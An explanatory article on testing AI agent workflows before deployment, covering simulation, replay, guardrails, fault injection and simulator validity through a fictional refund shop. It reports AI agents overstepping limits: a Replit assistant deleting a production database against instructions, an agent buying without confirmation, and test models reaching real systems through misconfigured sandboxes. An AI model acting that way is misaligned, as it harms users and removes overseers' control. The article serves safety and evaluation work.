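# Pre-deployment assurance for AI workflows: simulation, production replay, guardrails, confidence thresholds and deterministic constraints

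## What pre-deployment assurance is and what it has to establish

Pre-deployment assurance means showing, before an AI system goes into service, that it will behave acceptably under stated conditions and hand off the cases it cannot handle. It matters most for systems that take actions as well as answer questions, such as those that pay refunds, settle insurance claims, reply to support requests or change software code. Organisations use five techniques. Simulation and production replay provide evidence of how the system behaves. Guardrails, confidence thresholds and deterministic constraints limit what it can do once it is running, and organisations must design, set and test them before launch.

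An AI workflow is a business process in which a language model takes some of the steps. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read, write and follow instructions. A model that chooses its own next step and acts through other software is an agent. Each request it sends to that software, such as an instruction to look up an order, is a tool call.

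### One refund request

In a refund workflow at an online shop, a customer might write that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and ask for $60 back. The workflow passes the message to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call. The model calls the order database, which returns the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds. It then reads the refund policy, which covers damage in transit but not damage from use. The model has to determine whether the cracked lid is transit damage and whether the shop needs a photograph first. If it decides to pay, it sends a tool call with an order number and an amount, and the payment system moves the money. Engineers call this sequence of messages, tool calls and results a trajectory. Money moves only at the end, but a mistake at any earlier step can send it to the wrong place.

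This shop is an invention, and so are its figures:

- The workflow receives 10,000 refund requests a month, each for less than $200. Larger requests always go to staff.
- Left alone, it decides 300 of the 10,000 (3%) wrongly, in ways that no coded rule forbids.
- A wrong decision costs $80 on average.
- A staff review takes 6 minutes and costs $4.

Wrong decisions therefore cost the shop $24,000 a month. Having staff review every request would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000, more than the errors it could prevent. The shop has good reason to let the workflow act alone on most requests, provided it can narrow down where the 300 errors occur. Coded rules will not find them. A rule can block a $600 payment, but it cannot identify a $60 payment for a lid the customer cracked himself as wrong, because the order, date and amount are all valid.

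### What can go wrong

Operational risk here means the ways running the workflow can do damage, such as wrong payments, broken rules, lost or leaked data, and customers left without help. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose a method for deciding whether an organisation is ready to deploy an agent. They sort the risks into seven domains: failure to deliver the intended value, errors and unauthorised actions by the agent, harm to people, cyberattack, loss of privacy, service breakdown, and breach of law or policy. They have so far applied the method only to a fictional bank, and they present the domains as prompts for what to cover. The prompts are useful because an accuracy figure covers so few of these risks. For example, a refund workflow that decides every request correctly still leaves about 330 customers waiting if it goes down for a day with the order database.

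Real systems have failed in several of these ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents from 2024 and 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. When the same researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on simulated customer-service tasks, the most recent models had markedly fewer violations, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models. The test used only 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the result is more useful for deciding which errors to check for than for estimating how often a refund agent will make them.

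How much this matters depends on whether someone reviews the output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads each suggestion can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same failure rate may be unacceptable in a workflow that acts without human review.

### Why conventional software tests fall short

A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with a known right answer. Whatever determines whether a test passed is called a test oracle, a term that *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in *IEEE Computer*, explains for software built on language models. For a function that adds sales tax, the oracle is arithmetic. The cracked kettle case has countless acceptable replies and arguably two acceptable actions, since the agent might pay at once or ask for a photograph. *Towards Risk-free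 AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as a property of a distribution of outputs. The tester has to define a range of behaviour that allows legitimate variation but excludes real failures.

The behaviour also changes from run to run. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

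*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the top-scoring token when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy refund agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Given the same message, most runs start by looking up the order, but about one in fifty denies the refund without looking anything up. Halving the temperature cuts that chance to about one in a thousand.

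At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring token, which removes the random draw but leaves other sources of variation. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the make-up of a batch can shift the scores slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight shift can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ. The order database may also have changed since the last run.

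Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, ran each task five times, and found only modest consistency. Their measure for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for an agent that operates a computer using OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but about 36% on all ten. It had mixed results on the remaining tasks it solved, about 42% of the total, so a single test of any of these could have gone either way. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and later models may well do better, though the newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested showed no dependable gain in consistency.

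Checking only the final output also misses a lot. An agent that skips the order lookup but happens to pay the right amount will pass, though it will presumably pay the wrong amount at some point. Huo and colleagues therefore argue for testing the trajectory, and note that a bad decision at step 7 of a long run may not become visible until step 50. They also find no accepted measure of when testing is sufficient. Testers of ordinary code can measure the share of statements or branches that their tests execute, but that share reveals little about a system whose behaviour comes mostly from a model. Developers rely on judgement instead, and seem to favour testing basic function. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7 to 8% of tests cover security, performance, privacy and similar requirements, where several of the operational risks lie.

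### Evidence, and limits on behaviour

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes AI developers among those who can do this work, so the term does not imply an outside auditor. For a launch decision, it is more useful to define assurance narrowly, as evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. The argument has to explain why the test cases resemble the real ones, because a pass rate alone does not show how the system will perform with future customers.

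Cuneo and colleagues say such a requirement should specify the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population of cases, the workload, the version of the system and the treatment of uncertainty. For the shop, a usable claim might be that the current version of the workflow wrongly decides no more than 3% of requests under $200 like those of the past quarter, as judged by staff on a random sample, with a stated margin of error. "The agent is 97% accurate" leaves out most of these details. Huo and colleagues add that, before launch, an organisation should already be recording trajectories, know which failures are likely in its own field and have written acceptance criteria. It should also have run the complete workflow in a close copy of the live environment and arranged human oversight and a way to roll back.

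This kind of evidence does not stop a bad refund. Cuneo and colleagues therefore distinguish assurance, meaning what the organisation must demonstrate before deployment, from controls, which constrain the system in operation. IBM, which sells tools for both, similarly separates measuring what an agent does from governing what it is allowed to do.

Simulation and production replay provide evidence about how a workflow behaves. Simulation runs the workflow with simulated users and mock tools, so a test refund moves no money. Production replay runs a new version of the workflow on real cases recorded in production.

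The remaining techniques act on live cases. A guardrail uses a trained model to check inputs, outputs or actions, so it can be wrong. The shop might use one to flag messages that try to trick the agent into paying. A confidence threshold stops the system from acting alone when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set value. A deterministic constraint is a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same inputs and system state, such as a block in the payment system on any refund larger than the price paid. Each of these controls needs its own evidence, because a threshold set at the wrong value or a block that reads the wrong field gives no protection. For that reason, Cuneo and colleagues want tests to cover the assembled system with its controls in place.

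Whether a control is a guardrail or a constraint depends on what produces the verdict, but industry usage blurs the distinction. Cuneo and colleagues define a guardrail much as above, and because its detection may be imperfect, they want important prohibitions enforced independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, use the word for instructions in the model's prompt and warn that a model can ignore them. Others use it for fixed rules. A buyer who hears that a product "has guardrails" therefore learns very little about how the product enforces its limits. In the Replit case, the prohibition was an instruction to the model. If the database had withheld permission to delete, the agent could not have deleted anything, whether or not the model followed the instruction.

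### The operational envelope

Someone has to write down what the "stated conditions" are. The operational envelope is the written statement of which cases, actions and conditions a workflow is approved to handle. Tuan and Sanyal divide it into five parts and generate tests from a formal description of an industry's rules. (Tuan founded the company that develops the platform they evaluate.) For the refund workflow, the five parts might be:

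| Part | What it fixes | Refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do | Look up an order, ask the customer a question, refund less than $200, hand over to staff |
| Domain | The subjects it may deal with | Refund requests on the shop's own orders |
| Safety properties | What must hold in every run | Never refund more than the price paid; never refund an item twice |
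| Governance rules | Outside rules that bind its decisions | Consumer law and the refund policy |
| Autonomy level | How far it may act alone | Acts within its bounds, hands over when uncertain |

There are four autonomy levels, L0 to L3. At L0, a person approves every action, and at L1, a person approves a plan. At L2, the agent acts within set bounds and escalates when its confidence is low. At L3, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The refund workflow is at L2.

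Under this definition, a run complies with the envelope only if, at every step, the action is permitted, the subject lies within the domain, and all the safety properties and governance rules hold. The definition omits the autonomy level, so an agent that should have handed a case over but continued could still comply, unless the organisation writes the duty to hand over into one of the other parts. Checking compliance also requires somebody to be able to tell whether each rule holds. Refunding a customer for a lid he cracked himself breaches the refund policy, and hence the envelope, but no program can detect that from the order record. Detecting failures is a separate problem from defining them, and it accounts for most of the difficulty with the shop's 300 wrong decisions.

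*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, separates two questions: whether a plan lies within the valid operating domain, and how much freedom the agent has inside that domain. The second question includes a limit on how long the agent may run before a checkpoint, which the five-part version lacks. Because the questions are separate, the shop can require approval for every refund when the order database becomes unreliable, without rewriting the list of cases it accepts.

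### Cases that fall outside

Most refund requests will fall inside the envelope, like the $60 kettle. Others will be easy to recognise as outside it, such as a claim for $450, a message that matches no order, or a question about repairs. The shop needs an escalation path for these cases, meaning a defined route out of automatic handling to a person or a safe default.

The dangerous requests are those that fall outside the conditions the assurance covers without any sign that they do. Suppose the shop starts listing goods from other sellers, each with its own return terms, but the order records look the same as before. The agent applies the shop's own return policy to these goods too. Nothing triggers an escalation, and the logs show a routine refund.

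Tuan and Sanyal report something close to this at a Vietnamese commercial bank. An agent that screened new customers for money laundering was in shadow running, where it received live inputs but its outputs had no effect. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulation check then exposed the fault. These cases were nominally inside the envelope, since Vietnamese names were part of the agent's job, but the name rule could not handle them. Making a rule deterministic does not prevent this kind of error, because a wrong rule gives the same wrong verdict every time. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been responsible for the missed matches, not its supplier.

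Staff who review only the cases a workflow escalates will never see cases like this. To find them, the shop has to check a sample of the requests the workflow handled alone, or build tests around situations its designers suspect they overlooked.

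## Building a simulated test environment

A simulation runs the language model, instructions and surrounding code that the shop plans to launch, and imitates only the customer and the tools. The test has to be a conversation because the agent's right next step depends on what the customer has just written. Stiefel makes the same point against testing conversational agents with fixed questions and reference answers in *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, a podcast interview with Zhou Yu.

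A simulator has five parts: a scenario, a simulated user, imitation tools, a stopping rule and a grader.

### The scenario and the simulated user

A scenario sets out the starting facts and what counts as success. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a scenario a task and each attempt at it a trial, and runs several trials per task. For the cracked kettle, the scenario would contain the order record ($60, delivered four days ago, no earlier refunds), the refund policy, the customer's aim and the right outcome. *τ-bench* (2024), a public set of tests for customer-service agents, has much the same structure. In one airline case, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

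Whoever writes a scenario also decides how the lid really broke. In live traffic the shop may never find out, but in a simulation the cause is recorded and the grader can use it. The expected outcome must still depend on what the agent could have discovered. If the simulated customer lies consistently and sends a convincing photo, paying may be the right decision under the policy even though the claim is false.

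The simulated user is usually a second language model with private instructions, such as to play a customer who dropped the lid in the sink, wants $60 back, and will claim the lid arrived broken but admit the truth if asked directly. The simulator passes each of the agent's messages to this model, which writes the customer's reply. An agent that asks how the lid broke therefore gets a different conversation from one that refunds the money immediately. The user model also makes mistakes, such as confessing before the agent asks anything. This makes the test easier than intended, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations. Researchers have also compared simulated users with people to study whether they behave alike.

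### When to stop and how to grade

Some runs end naturally, when the customer is satisfied or the agent hands the case to staff. Others would go on indefinitely without a hard limit. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how agents cope with failing tools. Each run ended after 15 tool calls, and reaching the limit was treated as a result worth reporting. The limit was useful because, after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. The shop's simulator should keep running after the first payment to catch any second payment for the same kettle.

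The grader then labels the run as acceptable or not. Ordinary code can check the final records (one $60 refund on the right order) and the trajectory (a lookup before the payment). A language model can judge whether the agent explained its decision correctly. Code is safer wherever it can do the job, because a model's verdict may be wrong.

If the test checks only the final records, an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. The grader compared the database with its expected final state, and in the tasks the agent passed, the right outcome was no change. A correct hand-over also leaves the records unchanged, so the shop needs to check that the case has arrived in the staff queue with the order number and the reason.

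Graders also fail runs that deserve to pass. Anthropic describes a run that failed the evaluation as written, although the model had found a better solution for the user. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to find such cases. Two language models were given the transcript, policy and answer key for each failed airline run. They were told to blame the test only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the user, and if a flaw in the specification best explained the failure. Without such a review, the shop may spend a week correcting an agent that was right.

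### Imitation tools

Simulated tools have to return results that look real and stay consistent throughout a run. Suppose the agent looks up the kettle order and sees $60, asks the customer a question, and then sees $80 on a second lookup. If it refunds $80, the tester cannot tell whether the agent or the simulator caused the error. The records also have to reflect changes the agent makes. If a refund doesn't appear in the order record, an agent that checks for earlier refunds will find none and may pay again.

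Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe a tool with two functions:

*s*′ = *T*(*s*, *a*)

*o* = *O*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the records before the call, *a* is the call, *o* is the reply the agent sees, and *s*′ is the state afterwards, where the next call starts. A simulator can get *o* right and *s*′ wrong, and nobody will notice the error until a later call depends on it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly requires that a file one command creates in a simulated file system still exist when a later command lists the folder, though details specific to one session need only be plausible.

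**Scripted mocks** return answers that a programmer wrote in advance. The simplest gives the same order record for every query, while a better one is a small program with its own database. Mocks need few resources and behave the same way on every run, but they cover only what the programmer foresaw. If the agent searches by email address and the mock accepts only order numbers, the run fails even though the agent did nothing wrong. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-built tools as precise on the cases they were designed for but hard to extend to new ones.

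**Model-written results** avoid that work. In ToolEmu (2023), an early example, a language model played the tools, so testers could look for dangerous behaviour without building each one. Later systems add checks and memory. In *SynthTools* (2025), a model decides whether a call is valid, then answers it from stored data about the task. In Gecko, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and the data types, and a helper model looks for arguments that have the right form but make no sense. Gecko also keeps a running summary of the task, so that "apples in cart: 3" becomes 2 after the agent removes one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the code caught every error in form, but the helper models caught only 63 to 71% of the errors in meaning.

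They also measured how much simulating the tools affected the evaluation. A model judged whether agents had completed a set of tasks, once from runs with real tools and once from runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both conditions, so it passed about one failed run in eight.

Tools simulated by a model are least reliable when a call changes stored records. Liu and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the records before a call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the records afterwards. The models got the records right in 99 to 100% of cases when a call changed nothing, but in only 10 to 23% when it changed something, or 19 to 25% with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Part of the gap comes from the strict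 scoring, which required an exact match even on values such as the clock time. Such values were involved in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. The replies often gave no sign that the records were wrong. On calls that changed five fields, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply in 90% of cases and the right records in 2%.

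Some of the errors would be hard to spot in a log. Four models rejected a valid request to store wildlife observations, citing errors that the tool's code did not contain. One refused to mark a task as complete because it was "already completed", although the record it was given showed that it was not. Paying a refund is the same kind of call, since it may change the order, the payment ledger and the stock record at once. A model-written payment tool would therefore be least reliable when paying refunds, which is where the shop most needs it to be reliable.

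**Sandboxed copies** run the real software on separate machines with invented data. The shop could load its own order system with fictional orders and use a test version of the payment system. The real code updates the records, so they stay consistent. Setting up the copy, resetting it after each run and keeping it in step with the live version all take work. The starting data also matter. *MCP-Persona* (2026) notes that an imitation can fail a comparison with the real tool merely because it lacks a particular user's record. To prevent this, the paper's method rebuilds the starting state from each real run and loads it into the imitation.

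For the refund workflow, a sandboxed copy or a coded mock should handle orders and payments. A model can reasonably write the courier's notes or a product description, because an odd sentence there does little damage.

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that models under test had reached real systems through misconfigured environments. The shop therefore has to verify the environment's isolation before the first run and after every change.

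### Where scenarios come from

Refund staff can write the first scenarios from memory because they know which requests are common, which cause arguments and what the right answers are. Writing each case by hand is slow, so testers often create variants of existing ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) rewrites requests with synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions, then adds irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. Most of these changes don't affect the right outcome, so testers can reuse the expected answer.

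A second method combines each type of customer with each type of task in a grid. Five personas (such as a hurried, a confused and an angry customer) and six kinds of request give 30 scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal cite a commercial product from Lyzr that runs more than 20,000 simulations from such a grid. The grid produces varied conversations, but it tests a rule only if one of the combinations happens to involve it.

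Deriving test cases from the rules fixes that. In Tuan and Sanyal's procedure, each rule gets at least one positive case, where the agent should apply it correctly, and one negative case, where the agent should detect a violation. A rule that contains a number also gets cases just below and just above that number. Each action the agent may perform then gets cases that attempt to misuse it.

### Injected faults

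None of these methods covers tool failures, so testers cause them on purpose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes a fault, such as a wrong setting or an outage, from the service failure the agent observes, such as an error message or a long delay. It injects faults where the agent exchanges calls and results with the tool, which gives more control than damaging the software behind the tool.

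In ReliabilityBench, a small program around each tool draws a random number for every call. Depending on the draw, it lets the call through, returns an error message, or runs the tool and alters the result. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault rate λ per step and uses fixed random seeds, so that two versions of a system meet the same faults. If the draws are independent, the chance that a run with *n* tool calls meets at least one fault is

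1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

At λ = 0.1, a refund that takes five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault, so λ is not the share of disrupted runs.

The mix of faults matters more than the rate. Rabanser and colleagues made 30% of their faults timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate-limit refusals, 15% network failures, and 10% truncated, malformed or empty results. Nearly all of these give the agent an obvious sign of trouble, and none is a complete, plausible result with a wrong number.

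Kraishan tested that kind of error. Six models worked through 24 tasks in coded environments, with one fault in each disrupted run. Some faults produced an error message, while others silently altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent error. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the environments produce real errors of their own. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. Kraishan's models are older than today's leading ones, but *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 types of fault. The best of its five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Agents usually failed by confidently using wrong data.

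Refund tests also need to cover a fault that can occur in a live payment system, where the money is sent but the confirmation is lost. A simple fault injector does not produce this. When ReliabilityBench's program returns an error message, it never runs the tool, so trying again is safe. After a lost confirmation, an agent that tries again pays twice, and a test suite that contains only the simple timeout would have rewarded it for retrying.

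### A scenario set for the refund workflow

These methods give the shop a first set of 13 scenarios:

| Scenario | Set-up | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | $60 kettle, lid cracked in transit, photo attached | Refund $60 once |
| Damage from use | Customer dropped the lid and admits it if the agent asks | Ask, then refuse |
| Just below the limit | Valid claim for $199.99 | Refund $199.99 once |
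| At the limit | Same claim for $200.00 | Hand over |
| Just above the limit | Same claim for $200.01 | Hand over |
| Growing claim | Customer asks for $150, then adds a $70 item | Hand over |
| Repeat claim | Order record shows an earlier refund for the item | Refuse |
| Inflated claim | Customer paid $60 in a sale and asks for $90 | Refund $60 once |
| No matching order | Order number and email address match nothing | Hand over |
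| Another seller's goods | Item has its own return terms | Hand over |
| Failed lookup | Order database times out once, then works | Look up again, refund $60 once |
| Lost confirmation | Payment succeeds but the agent sees a timeout | Check the record, do not pay again |
| Wrong price | Customer's receipt shows $60, the lookup shows $84 | Hand over |

The three claims around the limit differ only in amount, so any difference in the agent's behaviour should come from the limit or from run-to-run variation. Running each of the 13 scenarios five times, for 65 runs in total, reduces the uncertainty from that variation. Eight of the scenarios should end without a payment, so an agent that did nothing would pass all eight if the grader checked only payments.

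Writing the set also exposes gaps in the operational envelope. If a customer sends two $150 requests on the same day, the envelope allows both because each is below $200. The shop may want a person to see them, and it has to decide whether it does before anyone can write down the right outcome.

### How much of the rulebook the tests reach

Thirteen scenarios cannot cover a regulated business, where the rules run to hundreds of pages. Tuan and Sanyal tested whether a model writes better scenarios when it works from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. They compared four methods in finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, across the United States and Vietnam. The first gave the model only the agent's role and the industry. The second crossed personas with scenario types. The third used retrieval to add text passages from the ontology, and the fourth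 supplied the full ontology with its structure intact. Together the methods produced 1,800 scenarios, in 60 suites of 30.

The researchers then measured coverage, the share of 125 regulatory requirements that at least one scenario tested. The ontology method reached 48.3% and the persona method 33.1%, a difference that held after correction for multiple comparisons. Plain prompting reached about 41% and retrieval about 45%, and after correction the ontology had no significant advantage over either (*p* = 0.243 and 1.0). The gap over personas also appeared when two other models wrote the scenarios. Personas alone are therefore a poor way to test compliance, but the results give buyers much less reason to pay for an elaborate ontology when a model can read the relevant rules.

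Even the best method left about half the requirements untested, and better coverage did not improve fault detection. The researchers planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions. The methods did not differ significantly in how often their suites contained a scenario that should expose a fault. When the scenarios were run, the ontology suites exposed 40% of the faults and the retrieval suites 57%. The ontology figure rose to 51% and 56% when the other two models wrote the scenarios, so the low score may be specific to one model.

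The same model wrote and judged the main set of scenarios, and the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, so independent judges might arrive at different figures. The study also measured only the tests that each method produced. No agent was deployed on the basis of those tests, so nobody knows whether the extra coverage would have prevented any bad decisions.

### What simulation reaches and what it misses

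Simulation suits common requests, which the shop can run hundreds of times in different wordings. It also suits long conversations, where the customer changes the claim or reveals a fact late, and rare conditions that someone can foresee, such as a database outage during the holiday sales. Its clearest advantage is with dangerous actions, because the shop can test, without risking real money, whether a persistent customer can talk the agent into a $5,000 refund.

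Testing with mock tools reveals little about the real software. A mock payment system will not reproduce a fault in the real one that nobody has noticed, or an order record that takes ten minutes to show a refund. Its response times are usually wrong too. A mock may answer in a few milliseconds when the live system takes eight seconds, which is long enough for the customer to write again or for the agent to repeat the call. A sandboxed copy of the real system reproduces more of its behaviour, but its response times will be little more realistic unless it runs under a realistic load.

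The set also contains only situations that a person or model thought to include. If nobody had told the testers about other sellers' goods, the set would have no scenario for them, and every test could still have passed. Generating tests from rules has the same limit. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a regulation missing from the ontology becomes a systematic blind spot.

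## Whether simulated results hold for real users

Suppose the refund workflow decides 97% of simulated requests correctly. To use this figure as an estimate of the success rate on real requests, the shop needs the simulation to have absolute validity, meaning that the simulated rate is close to the real one. If the shop is choosing between this version and another that scored 94%, the simulation needs only relative validity, meaning that it puts the versions in the right order.

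Let *r* be a version's success rate with real customers and *s* its rate in simulation. The simulator's error for that version is *b* = *s* − *r*. For versions 1 and 2,

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

If the simulator inflates both versions' scores by ten points, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the errors in the two scores differ by more than the true scores do.

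This could easily happen with refunds. In one of the shop's scenarios, the simulated customer dropped the kettle lid and admits it if the agent asks. A version of the agent that always asks how the damage happened will catch this customer every time. Real customers who want $60 back may well lie, so asking would catch fewer of them. The simulator therefore inflates the score of the version that asks, but not that of a version that never asks.

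### The τ-bench tests

The two main studies that replaced simulated customers with people both used τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tests. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a simulated customer, a written policy, and tools that work on a database of invented orders or bookings. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the one correct final state and include in its messages any information the task requires.

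The simulated customer's instructions are to reveal information gradually and invent nothing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. A real customer can lose patience with a slow refund and shop elsewhere.

The grader has known faults, such as passing an agent that does nothing. These faults matter less when people and simulated customers attempt the same tasks, because the same grader scores both.

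### People in place of simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

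The transcripts suggest why. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers also gave more details at the start and complained less when something went wrong, so the agent rarely had to deal with impatient customers or incomplete information.

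However, a lower success rate does not prove that a simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites research in which assistants scored lower with models trained on real users' messages, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or behave like humans, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the models struggling to follow a complex role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

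To compare simulators, they built a score from 0 to 100 that averages six measures. Four concern behaviour: style, the information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two concern how closely the agent's success rates, and the customers' ratings of the agent, match those from people. If a simulator shows some behaviour at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, their similarity is

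2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100

When simulating users, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for real people, which gives a similarity score of about 48 for politeness. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall similarity score of 76.0, compared with 92.7 between two groups of real people.

A tester mostly needs the agent to succeed and fail on the same tasks with simulated users as it would with people, and a simulator's overall score predicts this poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.1 points across difficulty levels, no more than the difference between one group of people and another. The median difference for the 31 simulators was about 12 points. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and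 also found that ranking simulators by how human they seem gives a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduce the agent's results.

Attempts to make a simulator more human can make its results less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but the gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

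The shop cannot use simulation to measure its 3% rate of wrong decisions, because a simulator that is typically off by 12 points cannot distinguish 3% from 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the shop would make 200 more wrong decisions a month and lose another $16,000.

### Errors that an average hides

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o. They first ran the 115 retail tasks, varying only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A shop that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

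They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. The tasks came in six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had always passed, so the simulated success rate across the levels averages 50% by design. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close to the simulated rate.

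The match disappears when the levels are separated. On the tasks the agent had never passed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On the tasks it had passed 60% of the time, it succeeded in 39.0%. The study's calibration error prevents such gaps from cancelling out, because it ignores their direction:

*E* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants, *E* was 15.1 points. Part of *E* is probably due to chance, because five failures in a row can be bad luck, and tasks chosen for failing five times will tend to do better on further attempts. This would not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of that drop.

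The error also differed between groups, at 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a difference that remained significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chen, that simulated customers show smaller differences between groups than real customers do. The shop could therefore launch a workflow that serves some customers much worse than others, even though its simulations showed no such problem.

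GPT-4o is now an old model. Zhou and colleagues confirmed with a newer agent that simulated success rates differ from human ones, but their participants were mostly white Americans who mainly spoke English, and they did not compare dialects. It is therefore not known whether the difference by dialect persists with current agents. The people in both studies were also role-playing. Someone who is really owed $60, or is really lying to get $60, has stronger reasons to argue or to give up, so the gap between simulation and live use could be larger than either study found.

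### Whether simulation picks the better version

Each of these studies tested only one agent with people. They show that the simulator's error *b* can be large, but not whether it changes from one version of an agent to the next.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested rankings without human customers in *GAUGE*. They examined a common release procedure in which simulated users talk to each candidate agent and a language model grades the transcripts. They ran 25 configurations of 14 models on the successor to τ-bench and compared the grader's ranking with the ranking from the benchmark's own outcome check. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the same order, and 0.93 when a different model played the users.

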